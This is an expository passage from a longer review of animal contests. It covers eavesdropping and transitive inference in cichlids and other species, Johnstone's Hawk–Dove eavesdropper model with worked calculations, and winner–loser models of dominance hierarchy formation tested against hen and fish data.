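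In *Transitive Inference in Humans (Homo sapiens) and Rhesus Macaques (Macaca mulatta)*, Jensen, Alkan and colleagues tried something similar to the extra win. They gave people and monkeys a block of trials with only F and G before teaching them a list of seven items, A to G. F therefore earned many rewards. Under reward-based models, this should have made F seem better than items above it and disrupted learning of the whole list, but that did not happen. Drake University's *relational learning* also reports results that reward-based models do not fully explain. These findings weaken Vasconcelos's conclusion for the animals tested, but a cichlid may solve the problem differently from a monkey. An experimenter could test this by showing a cichlid extra fights between D and E.

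### Four abilities in one species

Most experiments test one ability at a time, so it is hard to know whether a species that eavesdrops also shows loser effects. Hotta and colleagues (2015), in *The use of multiple sources of social information in contest behavior*, tested several abilities in *Julidochromis transcriptus*, another cooperatively breeding cichlid from Lake Tanganyika. They put two males of similar size in a tank for 30 minutes, long enough for one to become dominant. For the test, they put two males on opposite sides of a glass barrier and measured how long each spent rushing at the other with an open mouth in the first 30 seconds, before either fish's behaviour could much affect the other's.

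When the winner and loser of the same fight met again, the winner rushed at the glass much more and the loser kept his distance. When a winner met the loser of a different fight, the experimenters found no difference between them. This is evidence against winner and loser effects in this species. There were only 12 pairs, but the experimenters had not chosen which fish would win or lose, and this self-selection would have exaggerated any such effect.

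Watching a stranger win did not help either. In ten pairs, a male that had seen his opponent win rushed at that opponent about as much as the opponent rushed at him. The result changed when the bystander had already lost to one of the contestants. Male B lost to A, then watched A lose to a third male, C. When B met C, he rarely attacked and kept about as far away as males did from an opponent that had beaten them. Hotta and colleagues report that 11 of 12 males responded this way.

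They interpret this as transitive inference, since C beat A and A beat B. But a test with only three fish doesn't meet Vasconcelos's standard, because C had won his only fight and B had lost his. B is unlikely to have been avoiding every male he had seen win, because the simpler eavesdropping test failed. He could still have followed a simple rule, "avoid whoever beats the fish that beat me", without ranking all three.

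C was also probably a better fighter than B. He had beaten A, who had beaten B, and the experimenters discarded every trial in which C lost to A. If B could see some sign of C's strength, he might have held back even without watching C fight A. A control in which C beat A out of B's sight would have shown whether watching mattered, but none of the five experiments included one.

Other animals behave much like B. Vasconcelos describes an experiment in which pinyon jays submitted to a stranger after watching it dominate one of their own superiors in a dispute over a peanut. Hotta and colleagues also cite Hogue's hens, which can use what they see in a fight involving a bird they know but do not eavesdrop on fights between strangers.

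They suggest from this pattern that, in most species, transitive inference does not occur together with winner and loser effects or with eavesdropping on strangers. In a stable group, an animal keeps meeting the same rivals and can judge a newcomer by how it fares against them. A less social animal, such as a Siamese fighting fish, knows fewer rivals, so it has to rely on cruder information.

The main difficulty for this idea is *A. burtoni*. Hotta and colleagues count it among the species that use transitive inference, but Grosenick's bystanders had never met any of the five rivals, so whatever they knew about them came from eavesdropping. Lerena and colleagues' cichlids also breed cooperatively, yet fish assigned to win did significantly better in their next contests than fish assigned to lose. In fighting fish, the lack of evidence for transitive inference may only mean that nobody has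 tested for it thoroughly enough. Hotta and colleagues allow for exceptions, but with samples of 10 or 12 pairs, it is too early to say that even *Julidochromis* lacks the other abilities.

### Fighting in front of an audience

Contestants can also influence what bystanders learn by fighting differently when others are watching. Desjardins, Hofmann and Fernald (2012) tested this in *A. burtoni* in *Social Context Influences Aggressive and Courtship Behavior in a Cichlid Fish*. They put two dominant males of equal size in adjacent compartments, where they could threaten each other through a clear barrier, and varied the audience in a third compartment.

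The contestants bit, rammed and displayed less in front of a male four times their size than when nobody was watching. They attacked more in front of a single female ready to spawn. A smaller male made no detectable difference. When the audience was a male of their own size or a group of ten females, they attacked as often as they did unwatched but made fewer threatening displays.

Desjardins and colleagues suggest that the males gain by misleading their audience. A male that fights mildly may look harmless to a much larger rival, and one that fights hard may look more dominant to a female than he is. The experiment did not test whether any audience was misled, and the males may have just been afraid of the large fish. Even then, the large fish saw a milder fight than the males would have had in its absence. A bystander that judges contestants by how hard they fight, as the swordtails seemed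 to, could easily underestimate them.

Some animals hold back when a dominant bystander can see them. In groups of ten males and ten females, subordinate males chased others and courted females much more while the dominant male was inside his shelter. Fernald (2017) adds in *Cognitive skills and the evolution of social systems* that they sometimes began shortly before he went in, as if they expected him to. When the dominant male came out, he attacked within seconds, but he was no more likely to attack a male that had just been aggressive than one that had not, so he had apparently learned nothing about what happened while he was inside.

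### Announcing the result

An animal that wins can also signal its victory to others that didn't see the fight. *After the fight* (Radford, Morris-Drake and Arbon, 2025) reviews the sounds that animals make once a contest is over. In one species of mangrove crab, males make a sound by rubbing parts of their bodies together, but only after winning a fight. Tropical boubous are African birds that defend territories in pairs. After experimenters simulated an intrusion, winning pairs sang a distinctive duet and losing pairs stayed silent.

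One explanation is that the winner is discouraging the loser from trying again, which biologists call browbeating. The best evidence comes from Pacific field crickets. Two males normally fight less after one has beaten the other, but this reduction disappeared when experimenters surgically muted the winners. So a loser's later restraint, which looks like a memory of defeat, can depend on what the winner does after the fight. In the mangrove crabs, losers were a third as likely to start another fight if the winner had made his sound. This is weaker evidence, because a crab that wins easily may be more likely to make the sound.

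The other explanation is that winners display to advertise to rivals and potential mates that took no part in the fight. In another species of field cricket, winners displayed more in front of other males than in front of females alone or with no audience. In little blue penguins, playing a contest winner's calls raised rival males' stress levels more than playing a loser's. The males were also less likely to call threateningly at winners when the experimenters simulated a challenge. A bird that hears only the victory call may learn to be careful, but it does not learn how close the fight was, which made a difference to the swordtails.

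Losers call as well, though Radford and colleagues found fewer examples. Male black-capped chickadees are more likely to sing after losing a territorial contest, possibly to show they are still prepared to fight. In social groups, many calls by losers may instead signal submission, which could prevent further attacks. Radford and colleagues predict that a loser that wants to appease the winner without telling everyone else should use quiet, high-pitched calls, because these do not carry far. Victory calls meant for a wide audience should be louder. If they are right, an animal that can't see the fight will often learn who won but not who lost, and it would need to know both to rank either of them by transitive inference.

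## Whether watching makes fights rarer

*Eavesdropping and animal conflict* (Johnstone, 2001) presents a mathematical model in which more encounters escalate when animals can watch each other's contests, even though bystanders such as the swordtails tend to leave winners alone. Later models give different results depending on whether the players are related and whether some are stronger than others.

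### A third strategy

Johnstone added a third type of player to the Hawk–Dove game, the eavesdropper, which plays dove against an opponent that won its last contest and hawk against one that lost it. Animals meet at random in a very large population and never face the same opponent twice. As in the ordinary game, they are all equally good fighters. An animal that yields counts as the loser. When two doves meet, chance decides which takes the resource and counts as the winner.

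Write h, d and e for the shares of hawks, doves and eavesdroppers, which add up to 1, and wH, wD and wE for the chance that an animal of each type won its last contest. A hawk wins half of its contests with other hawks and all of its contests with doves. An eavesdropper yields to the hawk if the hawk won last time, which has probability wH, and otherwise fights it. So overall

wH = h/2 + d + e(1 + wH)/2.

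The chance of winning appears on both sides because each win makes the next one more likely. It settles after a few contests, and solving for it gives the first of these three expressions:

wH = (1 + d)/(2 − e)

wD = d/(2 − e)

wE = (1 + 2d)/(4 − 2e)

*Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict* (Baker, Dall and Rankin, 2012) gives a more general form of these equations, which reduces to Johnstone's model when the players are unrelated.

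A hawk never yields, so it is injured in every contest it loses, and its average payoff is V·wH − C(1 − wH). A dove is never injured, so it averages V·wD. An eavesdropper fights a hawk only if the hawk lost its last contest, and it fights another eavesdropper only if both lost theirs. The share of its encounters that escalate is therefore x = h(1 − wH) + e(1 − wE)². The eavesdropper loses half of these fights, so it averages V·wE − Cx/2.

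At equilibrium all three types must do equally well. For hawks and doves, this means that

V(wH − wD) = C(1 − wH).

From the expressions above, wH − wD is 1/(2 − e) and 1 − wH is h/(2 − e). The denominators cancel and leave h = V/C, exactly the share of hawks in a population without eavesdroppers. Requiring eavesdroppers to do equally well fixes the other two shares:

e = 8V(C − V) / (C(C + 8V))

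d = (C − V) / (C + 8V)

Both are positive whenever the harm from an injury exceeds the value of the resource, so there are always some eavesdroppers when a record of past fights could be useful.

### More fights, and lower payoffs for everyone

With V = 2 and C = 4 again, the population settles at 50% hawks, 40% eavesdroppers and 10% doves. The chance of having won the last contest is 69% for a hawk, 37.5% for an eavesdropper and 6% for a dove.

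| Who meets | Share of all encounters | Chance of escalating | Escalated fights, as a share of all encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hawks | 25% | 100% | 25% |
| Hawk and eavesdropper | 40% | 31% | 12.5% |
| Two eavesdroppers | 16% | 39% | 6.25% |
| Any pair with a dove | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| All encounters | 100% | | 43.75% |

Without eavesdroppers, only 25% of encounters escalate. Each animal's average payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.125, and this includes the eavesdroppers themselves.

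The increase in escalated fights is proportionally larger when fighting is more dangerous. If the harm from an injury is four times the value of the resource, eavesdroppers reach their maximum share, half of the population, and escalated fights rise from about 6% of encounters to 17%.

Eavesdropping spreads despite this because eavesdroppers do better than other animals when they are rare. Suppose one eavesdropper joins a population of half hawks and half doves. Three quarters of the hawks won their last contest, but only a quarter of the doves did. The eavesdropper attacks the opponents that lost, which are half of those it meets and mostly doves, so only 12.5% of its encounters become escalated fights. If it attacked half of its opponents at random, 25% would. Its average payoff is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for everyone else.

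As eavesdroppers become more common, they meet one another more often. In these meetings, an opponent's last result does not help predict whether it will attack, because eavesdroppers act on their opponents' records rather than their own.

Eavesdroppers also make winning more valuable. At equilibrium, they make up 40% of a hawk's opponents. They yield to a hawk that has just won, so it gets 2, but fight back against one that has just lost, so it averages −1. A win therefore adds 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 to the hawk's expected payoff from its next contest, on top of the resource worth 2 it has just gained. In a passage quoted in Scientific American's *Eavesdropping Increases Violence Among Animals*, Johnstone writes that this reputation "effectively adds to the value of the contested resource".

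In the example, animals now play hawk in 70% of cases, up from 50%. If they chose without regard to their opponents, both sides would attack in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of encounters, up from 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. The extra aggression therefore adds 24 fights per 100 encounters, while avoiding likely fighters prevents about 5, which brings the actual figure to 43.75%.

In this model, avoidance can never offset the extra fights eavesdropping causes, because the share of hawks stays at V/C. Fights between hawks therefore remain as common as before, at (V/C)² of all encounters, the figure Geritz (2011) gives for the ordinary game in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*. Eavesdroppers sometimes escalate and replace only doves, which never do, so the total number of fights has to rise.

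In the game without eavesdropping, extra aggression would correct itself as hawks became rarer. But hawks don't become rarer when there are eavesdroppers, who mostly give way to them. One version of Baker and colleagues' model supports this explanation, because fighting falls back towards its level without eavesdropping as eavesdroppers become worse at telling winners from losers.

All of this assumes that bystanders respond only to who won. *Better Feared than Loved*, an economic model of human conflict, finds that under that assumption, the side with the less fearsome reputation may attack to show that it is tougher than people expect. If bystanders also judge each side by whether it chooses to fight, the more feared side has the stronger reason to attack, because holding back would make it look weak. It might then start a fight mainly to keep its reputation.

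### When the players are related

Animals often live near their relatives, and selection favours restraint towards an opponent that carries the same genes. Baker and colleagues therefore added relatedness, r, to Johnstone's model. An animal whose type makes up a share f of the population meets its own type with probability r + (1 − r)f instead of f. Animals meet at random when r = 0 and meet only their own type when r = 1.

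With V = 2 and C = 4, their equations give these rates of escalated fights:

| Relatedness | Without eavesdroppers | With eavesdroppers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 32% |
| 1/3 | 0% | 25% |
| Above about 0.6 | 0% | 0% |

Relatedness, not watching, explains why relatives fight less than strangers in both columns. At each of the first three levels of relatedness, eavesdropping still increases fighting. At r = 1/3, nobody would fight without eavesdropping, because the whole population would be doves. When eavesdropping is possible, the whole population eavesdrops and a quarter of encounters escalate.

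Baker and colleagues did find some conditions under which related animals fight less with eavesdropping than without it. Relatedness must be moderate, the harm from an injury must only slightly exceed the value of the resource, and eavesdroppers must be wrong about the last result almost half of the time. When injuries do so little harm relative to the resource's value, most animals would be hawks without eavesdropping. An eavesdropper whose information is this unreliable attacks only about half of its opponents, so it is less aggressive than the hawk it replaces.

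This hardly counts as a benefit of watching, since the animals learn almost nothing from it. The exception also disappears when Baker and colleagues change how the strategies are inherited. In the version above, each genotype produces only hawks, only doves or only eavesdroppers. If one genotype can produce a mixture of all three, eavesdropping always makes escalated fights more common.

### When some animals are stronger

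In Johnstone's model, two hawks that fight each have an even chance of winning, so a bystander that sees an animal win learns only that the winner is more likely to be a hawk. If strength affects who wins, the bystander can also learn something about how well the winner fights, which is more useful.

Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt (2007), in *Social Eavesdropping*, assume the opposite extreme, that the stronger animal always wins. Each animal has a strength between 0 and 1 and knows its own strength but not its opponent's. A fight harms both animals, and it harms them more if they are closely matched, because it takes longer to find out who is stronger. Each animal fights if its strength is above some threshold and otherwise yields.

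To calculate the threshold, t, in a simple case, suppose that strengths are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the resource is worth 1, two animals that both hold back get ½ each, and a fight does each side harm equal to 1 minus the difference in strength. An animal exactly at the threshold meets a weaker opponent with probability t. That opponent will yield, so being willing to fight gains the animal the other half of the resource, or t/2 averaged over all encounters. A stronger opponent will fight and beat it, and the harm from these defeats, averaged the same way, is (1 − t²)/2. At the threshold the gain equals the harm, so t = 1 − t², which gives t ≈ 0.62. The strongest 38% of animals are willing to fight, and about 15% of encounters escalate.

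Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt then put animals from above this threshold into groups of three. Two fight while the third watches. The watcher then attacks the loser while the first winner watches. If the original loser loses again, the two winners have each seen the other win and must decide whether to fight. In the simple case above, an animal should fight only if its strength is above 0.92. Only about a fifth of the animals that would attack a stranger are strong enough to attack one they have seen win.

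If the watcher instead loses to the original loser, it should never attack the original winner, because it is certain to be beaten. Hotta and colleagues' cichlids behaved much like this, keeping their distance from a male that had beaten a fish they themselves had lost to. To produce this pattern in the model, an animal only has to treat observed winners differently after a loss than after a win, which requires no reasoning about rank.

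The effect depends entirely on differences in strength. If every animal were equally strong, the eavesdroppers in Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt's model would learn nothing from a win and would be as ready to fight the winner as any other animal. Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt also expect a weaker effect if the stronger animal usually wins but not always, though they could not solve that version of the model. They mention a 2003 model by McElreath in which reputation also tended to reduce fighting.

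Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt present their result as a contrast with Johnstone's, but their model leaves out most of the reason fighting increased in his. It fixes an animal's readiness to fight a stranger at the level it would have if nobody were watching. Eavesdropping affects only the choices made in the third contest, and since the model ends there, an animal gains nothing by being seen to win it. In a group that stays together, winning that contest could deter challengers for a long time, so the threshold for fighting might be well below 0.92.

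So the model gives good reason to think that bystanders are more likely to avoid animals they have seen win when strength varies, but it doesn't show whether this outweighs the incentive to fight for a reputation. Finding out would require a model in which strength varies, animals keep meeting, and they can choose to fight a stranger because others are watching.

### What would tell the models apart

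Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt cite the experiments on swordtails and Siamese fighting fish as support, since bystanders in both were more cautious with winners they had watched. However, eavesdroppers in Johnstone's model also avoid winners. The models differ in how much fighting they predict across the whole group, but the experiments measured only how a bystander treated its next opponent.

The same problem affects field evidence from songbirds. In *Eavesdropping in a territorial songbird communication network*, territory owners heard an intruder interact with their neighbours before facing it themselves. They kept their distance if the intruder had seemed willing to escalate, and quickly came close if it had not. An intruder could evidently gain from appearing aggressive. But the intruders were recordings, so the experiment could not show whether real birds become more aggressive for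 this reason.

Wojas and colleagues compared their corncrakes, which had heard a fight before the intruder arrived, with males from an earlier experiment, which had not. Their birds made more of the soft calls that precede an attack, but they attacked the loudspeaker about as often as the earlier males attacked strangers. Overhearing a fight did not seem to make attacks rarer in this species. Comparing two separate experiments is a weak test, though, and both models require eavesdroppers to distinguish winners from losers, which these birds failed to do.

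A better experiment would run a full series of contests within each group of animals, let the others watch in some groups and block their view in others, and count every escalated fight. Each condition would include groups of closely matched animals and groups whose members differ a lot in size. If the incentive to build a reputation dominates, watching should increase fighting among matched animals. Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt's model implies that watching makes no difference among perfectly matched animals and reduces attacks on winners in the varied groups. It is not clear whether anyone has run such an experiment.

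Desjardins and colleagues' work on *A. burtoni* provides the closest evidence on the incentive to build a reputation. A contestant might later have to fight a bystander male of similar size, so an animal building a reputation should fight harder in front of him. With such a male watching, the contestants attacked no more often than they did with no bystander, and they displayed less. This counts somewhat against the incentive, at least in that species, although the experiment was too short for a reputation to bring any benefit.

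Baker and colleagues propose repeating the swordtail experiment with trios of fish that vary in how closely they are related, or comparing related species whose populations are more or less mixed. Either study would test their prediction that animals eavesdrop most at intermediate relatedness, but researchers would have to count all fights to learn whether eavesdropping makes fights rarer among relatives.

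Even a good laboratory result would need careful interpretation, because all three models describe behaviour that evolved over many generations. Fish from a species that has always fought in view of others may stay just as aggressive when an experimenter puts up a screen. The experiment would then find no effect, even if being watched had made the species so aggressive in the first place.

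## How single results add up to a hierarchy

Johnstone's model and its successors predict how often animals fight, but not whether the results add up to a hierarchy. In Masure and Allee's flock of 13 pullets, the results formed an almost perfectly linear order. The simplest explanation is that the pullets already differed in fighting ability when they met, and the order reflects those differences.

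In 1951, H. G. Landau showed mathematically that this explanation rarely works. *Modelling dominance hierarchies under winner and loser effects* (Kura, Broom and Kandler, 2015) summarises his result as showing that differences in traits such as age or size cannot by themselves produce hierarchies like those in nature.

### Why ability is not enough

The difficulty comes from upsets. Suppose A is stronger than B, B is stronger than C, one fight settles each pair's relationship, and the stronger animal wins with probability p. The three form a cycle if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which has probability p × p × (1 − p), or if all three results are reversed, which has probability (1 − p) × (1 − p) × p. The total is p(1 − p), so if the stronger animal wins 90% of the time, 9% of trios form cycles.

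Ten animals contain 120 trios, and a single cycle is enough to spoil a linear order. To find the chance that a whole group is linear, add the animals one at a time, from strongest to weakest. The kth animal fits into the existing order if it beats the bottom j of the k − 1 animals already there and loses to the rest, which has probability (1 − p)^j × p^(k − 1 − j). Adding this up over every possible j gives the chance that the kth animal fits in somewhere, and multiplying these chances for all the animals gives the chance of a linear hierarchy:

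| Chance that the stronger animal wins | 3 animals | 4 animals | 7 animals | 10 animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 38% | 0.2% | 0.00001% |
| 70% | 79% | 46% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 91% | 75% | 22% | 2.5% |
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 86% | 70% |

In the top row, where the animals are equally strong, the formula reduces to n!/2^(n(n − 1)/2) for a group of n. *The Fragility of Individual-Based Explanations of Social Hierarchies* (Chase and Lindquist, 2016) gives the same formula.

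The table assumes the same p for every pair. In a real group, upsets should be most common between animals of similar strength, which makes cycles less likely, because an upset between neighbours in rank only swaps them. However, *Hierarchical development of dominance through the winner-loser effect and socio-spatial structure* points out that most animals' abilities probably lie close to the average, so many pairs will be nearly even. If p were the same for every pair, the stronger hen would have to win more than 99% of the time for us to expect only one cycle among the 286 trios in Masure and Allee's flock.

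The explanation still fails if each pair fights many times. The stronger hen would win most fights and the weaker one would keep winning some, but Masure and Allee never saw the roles in a pair of pullets reverse.

### Two ways of keeping score

Winner and loser effects can produce a hierarchy even among animals that start out equal. An animal that wins its first fight, perhaps by luck, becomes more likely to win the next, against any opponent. Differences in confidence or ability grow until upsets are rare. At any given time, each animal brings the same level of confidence or ability to a fight whoever its opponent is, so the relationships tend to form a single order. According to Kura and colleagues, Landau found that adding such effects gave hierarchies similar to natural ones.

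Modellers have two standard ways of writing this down. Lindquist and Chase (2009), in *Data-Based Analysis of Winner-Loser Models of Hierarchy Formation in Animals*, set out both. In the model that Bonabeau, Theraulaz and Deneubourg published in 1999, every animal starts with a score of 0. A win adds a fixed amount to its score and a loss subtracts a fixed amount. If the scores of animals i and j are Fi and Fj, then i beats j with probability

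1 / (1 + e^(−η(Fi − Fj))).

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that gives 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 0% or 100% as they move apart. The constant η determines how much a given difference in scores affects the chance of winning. If η is 1 and each result changes a score by 1, the first fight leaves the animals at 1 and −1, and the winner has an 88% chance of winning a rematch. If it wins again, its chance of winning a third fight is 98%.

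In Dugatkin's 1997 model, a win multiplies an animal's ability by 1 + W and a loss multiplies it by 1 − L, where W and L are the strengths of the winner and loser effects. An animal's chance of winning is its share of the pair's total ability, Fi/(Fi + Fj). If two animals both start at 10 and W = L = 0.1, then after one fight the winner has 11 and the loser 9, so the winner's chance in a rematch is 11/20, or 55%. If it wins again, the abilities become 12.1 and 8.1, and its chance rises to 12.1/20.2, or about 60%. It would need 11 wins in a row, counting the first, to reach 90%.

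Dugatkin's rule for who wins is Bonabeau's with η = 1 if ability is measured on a logarithmic scale, except that wins and losses change it by slightly different amounts. One animal's share of the pair's total ability is a logistic function of the difference between the logarithms of their abilities. Multiplying an ability is the same as adding to its logarithm, so with W = L = 0.1, a win adds about 0.095 to the logarithm and a loss subtracts about 0.105.

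The models differ more in what determines whether animals fight. In Bonabeau's model, the chance that two animals interact is the product of two logistic functions, one for each animal's score, so an animal with many losses takes part in fewer contests. In Dugatkin's model, each animal decides separately whether to fight. If only one chooses to fight, it wins by default, and if neither does, their abilities stay the same.

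Later accounts differ on how animals in Dugatkin's model decide whether to fight. According to Kura and colleagues, an animal fights if its current ability divided by its initial ability is at least some threshold θ. It knows only its own ability and assumes that its opponent is still at the starting value. Lindquist and Chase instead divide by the maximum ability. Kura and colleagues report that Dugatkin set θ to 1, so under their rule every animal is willing to fight at the start. Under Lindquist and Chase's rule, no animal would ever start fighting if the maximum were higher than the starting value. Kura and colleagues' account is therefore easier to reconcile with Dugatkin's results.

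### What each effect produces on its own

Dugatkin simulated groups of four animals for 1,000 interactions, with values of W and L from 0 to 0.5. With winner effects alone, every animal ended up with a clear rank, whatever the value of W. No animal ever fell below its starting ability, so none of them retreated, and all 1,000 interactions were fights despite the clear ranking.

Loser effects alone gave a clear top animal and an unclear order below it. An undefeated animal stays at its starting ability and keeps fighting. A single loss puts an animal below the threshold for fighting, and without a winner effect it can never rise above it again. Each fight therefore leaves one more animal unwilling to fight, and after three fights only one of the four is still willing. The other three yield to it but also retreat from one another, so their order is never settled. When Dugatkin combined the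 two effects, a stronger winner effect gave more of the animals a clear position, though the hierarchy was not always linear.

He ran each combination only once. Kura and colleagues ran each one 10,000 times and found nearly linear hierarchies on average in every case. This does not necessarily contradict his result for loser effects, because their index of linearity ignores encounters in which both animals retreat. With loser effects alone, both animals soon retreat in every encounter among the bottom three.

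The pattern changes when animals cannot decline to fight. *Modeling the acquisition of social rank in crayfish* (Hock and Huber, 2006) simulated groups of four crayfish in which every close approach led to a contest. Strong winner effects quickly produced a few high-ranking despots, while strong loser effects quickly produced animals of distinctly low rank. When the two effects were balanced, the ranks separated more gradually. The model fitted data from real crayfish better when loser effects were stronger. Hock and Huber also let the effects fade, with about two thirds of a change remaining after 40 minutes. They based this on an experiment in which crayfish won 10 out of 10 fights immediately after a win and 8 out of 10 after a 40-minute gap, while controls won 5 out of 10.

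Their rule for updating scores came from Hemelrijk, whose models give surprising results more weight, much as Perkes and Laskowski's Bayesian animals do. After a fight, the winner's score rises and the loser's falls by a step size multiplied by the chance that the winner would have lost. If an animal with a score of 15 beats one with 5, each score changes by a quarter of a step, but if the lower-scoring one wins, each changes by three quarters. In Hemelrijk's *An individual-orientated model of the emergence of despotic and egalitarian societies*, the step size represents how fierce the fighting is. Virtual species with large steps developed much steeper hierarchies than species with small ones. In the species with large steps, some members lost repeatedly and drifted away from the rest of the group.

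In these basic models, animals cannot recognise their opponents. Lindquist and Chase mention that Dugatkin and Earley later added individual recognition. In that version, winner and loser effects no longer changed the chance of a strictly linear hierarchy.

A stable hierarchy need not be linear, so recognition could make hierarchies more stable, as biologists have long thought, without making them more linear. If A remembers beating B, that memory helps to settle their next dispute but has no bearing on A's first meeting with C. If every pair relied only on its own history, each relationship could be very stable, but the group would be no more likely to be linear than if each relationship had been decided by a coin toss, which for four equal animals gives a 38% chance. Winner and loser effects produce linear orders because they carry over to other opponents. If memory for individuals replaced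 those effects, the result of one pair's fight would no longer influence the others.

### Fourteen groups of hens

Most of these models can produce a linear order, but that is weak evidence for any one of them because, as Chase and Lindquist point out, very different processes can lead to the same final pattern. Following a hierarchy fight by fight as it forms is more informative.

Lindquist and Chase had the data to do this. Two observers, working in shifts for six hours a day over two days, had recorded every aggressive contact in 14 groups of four Leghorn hens, starting when the hens met. Of the 7,257 interactions, 95% were pecks and the rest were jumps and clawing. No two hens shared a group more than once, and all 14 groups eventually formed a linear hierarchy.

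Nobody can directly measure the "ability" or "score" in the models, so Lindquist and Chase rewrote the equations in terms of wins and losses. They counted each peck as a win for the hen that gave it and a loss for the hen that received it, then checked separately which hens interacted and which won.

Bonabeau's rule for who interacts did not fit. If it were right, a hen's chance of interacting should rise along an S-shaped curve as her record improved, and no such curve appeared. Dugatkin's model draws pairs at random, which looked closer to the truth. The share of pecks in each pair ranged from 11%, between the two lowest-ranking hens, to 21%, between the second and third. Lindquist and Chase found no significant difference from equal shares. (Their test statistic, 0.188, is what these shares would give with six pecks in total. With all 7,257 it would be about 227, although pecks are far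 from independent, so that figure overstates the evidence. The lowest two hens may really have pecked each other less.)

The rules for who wins did somewhat better. A hen's chance of winning rose with her record relative to her opponent's, roughly along Bonabeau's curve. But the hen with the better record won about 10 percentage points less often than the curve predicted, and the shortfall varied unpredictably. Dugatkin's rule gives the same kind of curve and has the same problem. Hemelrijk's rule predicts straight lines, but the data were S-shaped.

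The models' hierarchies also formed at the wrong speed. Lindquist and Chase simulated one group of hens with each model, choosing favourable settings and using the same sequence of pairs as in the real group. In Bonabeau's model, the final order was settled within the first five interactions. In Dugatkin's, the eventual top animal did not reach that position until after 300 interactions. The real hierarchy formed at a speed between the two.

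Changing the settings would probably not fix this. In the hen data, only 138 of the 7,257 interactions (1.9%) reversed the direction of the previous one between the same two hens, and half of these came within the first 60 interactions in a group. A winner–loser model makes reversals this rare only if its effects are large, and large effects fix the whole order almost immediately. Yet some hens rose in the group long after the start, mainly by pecking hens they already outranked and rarely by reversing a relationship. This pattern is hard to reproduce with a single score per animal, but easy if each hen remembers who has beaten whom.

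This is one reason Lindquist and Chase object to leaving out individual recognition. They cite experiments in many species. In one, hermit crabs that had spent 30 minutes together remembered each other for up to four days.

The test itself has a weakness, because hens peck in bursts. The number of bursts of d pecks was roughly proportional to d^(−1.6), or about one burst of ten pecks for every 40 single pecks. Lindquist and Chase count a burst of ten as ten victories and change both hens' scores after each one. If a burst is really one contest whose loser has already given in, this method gives the models the wrong scores. It also makes reversals look rarer than they are, because most pecks in a burst repeat the one before. Lindquist and Chase accept that there may be better ways to turn pecks into scores, but see no basis for choosing one. They also acknowledge that this is a single data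 set from one species, while Bonabeau and colleagues based their model on wasps and Hemelrijk was mainly interested in primates.

### Fish that met twice

If a hierarchy mostly reflects ability, separating a group and putting it back together should produce the same order. Chase, Tovey and colleagues tested this with cichlid fish in *Individual differences versus social dynamics in the formation of animal dominance hierarchies* (2002). As Chase and Lindquist describe the experiments, groups of four fish formed a hierarchy, spent two weeks apart, long enough to forget one another, and then met again. For comparison, isolated pairs went through the same procedure.

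The same fish was dominant at both meetings in 94% of the isolated pairs. In the groups of four, this was true of only 75% of the pairs, and only 27% of the groups formed the same order both times. If each of the six pairs in a group had been as consistent as the isolated pairs, and independent of the others, about 69% of the groups (0.94^6) would have formed the same order.

Ability still mattered, since random reshuffling would restore the original order in only one group in 24, or about 4%. But being in a group evidently changed the outcome for many pairs. Chase and colleagues concluded that differences between individuals cannot generally explain linear hierarchies.

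This counts against the idea that ability determines rank, but not against winner and loser effects. In Bonabeau's and Dugatkin's models, lucky early wins decide who ends up on top, so a group that starts again should often form a different order. Another experiment that Chase and Lindquist describe is a more serious problem for these models. It used a cichlid that shows a loser effect but no winner effect. Fish that had lost a fight lost 87% of their next contests in isolated pairs, but only 59% in groups of four, which was not significantly different from chance. Almost all of the evidence for these effects comes from isolated pairs, and when Lindquist and Chase wrote, they knew of only one study that had checked whether the effects hold in groups. If they are much weaker there, they may not be strong enough to organise a hierarchy.

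There is also evidence that the effects persist in groups. Bekoff and Dugatkin (2000), in *Winner and loser effects and the development of dominance relationships*, studied three litters of young coyotes. The top-ranking pups showed winner effects, the lowest-ranking pups showed loser effects, and the middle-ranking pups showed neither. A modified version of Dugatkin's model predicted this pattern. Franz, McLean and colleagues, in *Self organizing dominance hierarchies in a wild primate population*, tested for winner and loser effects among male baboons in Amboseli and reported the first evidence from a wild population that hierarchies partly organise themselves.

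Nobody assigned the coyotes' wins and losses, though, so differences in ability could have produced the same pattern. Field studies of wild animals have the same problem and must handle it statistically. One experiment on small groups did assign wins and losses at random. Assigned losers tended to end up at the bottom, and the order "winner, neutral, loser" appeared more often than expected by chance. So it seems too early to conclude that winner and loser effects disappear in groups.

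### How hens get rid of cycles

Lindquist and Chase believe that hens form linear hierarchies because they keep track of one another's relationships as well as their own. Their main evidence is that cycles, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A, rarely last. Chase and Lindquist report that 15 of the 56 trios in 14 groups of four hens became cycles at some point, and all but one of these later turned into a linear order. The remaining cycle formed shortly before the observations ended.

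On average, a cycle lasted for 5.2 interactions in the group before one of its relationships reversed, compared with 54.3 for a linear trio. The median times were about 2 minutes for cycles and 49 minutes for linear trios.

Something about a cycle makes a reversal more likely. Both kinds of trio have three relationships, and reversing any one of them changes the pattern, so if all reversals were equally likely, both kinds should last equally long.

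Chase and Lindquist turned this into a model with two rules: every pair interacts, and cycles become linear much more often than linear trios become cycles. They started each simulation with random relationships, then repeatedly picked a trio. They made a cyclic trio linear with probability α and a linear trio cyclic with probability β. A single trio is then linear a fraction α/(α + β) of the time. Larger groups need a lower β. With α = 0.95, β must be as low as 0.008 for a group of five to be linear about 90% of the time, and as low as 0.002 for a group of seven.

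These rules produce hierarchies that are usually linear but occasionally break down briefly, as real ones do. But the model nearly assumes what it is meant to explain, because a rule that removes cycles is bound to produce a linear hierarchy. Chase and Lindquist themselves call the result "in some sense" unsurprising. The model also doesn't explain how a hen comes to reverse one relationship rather than another.

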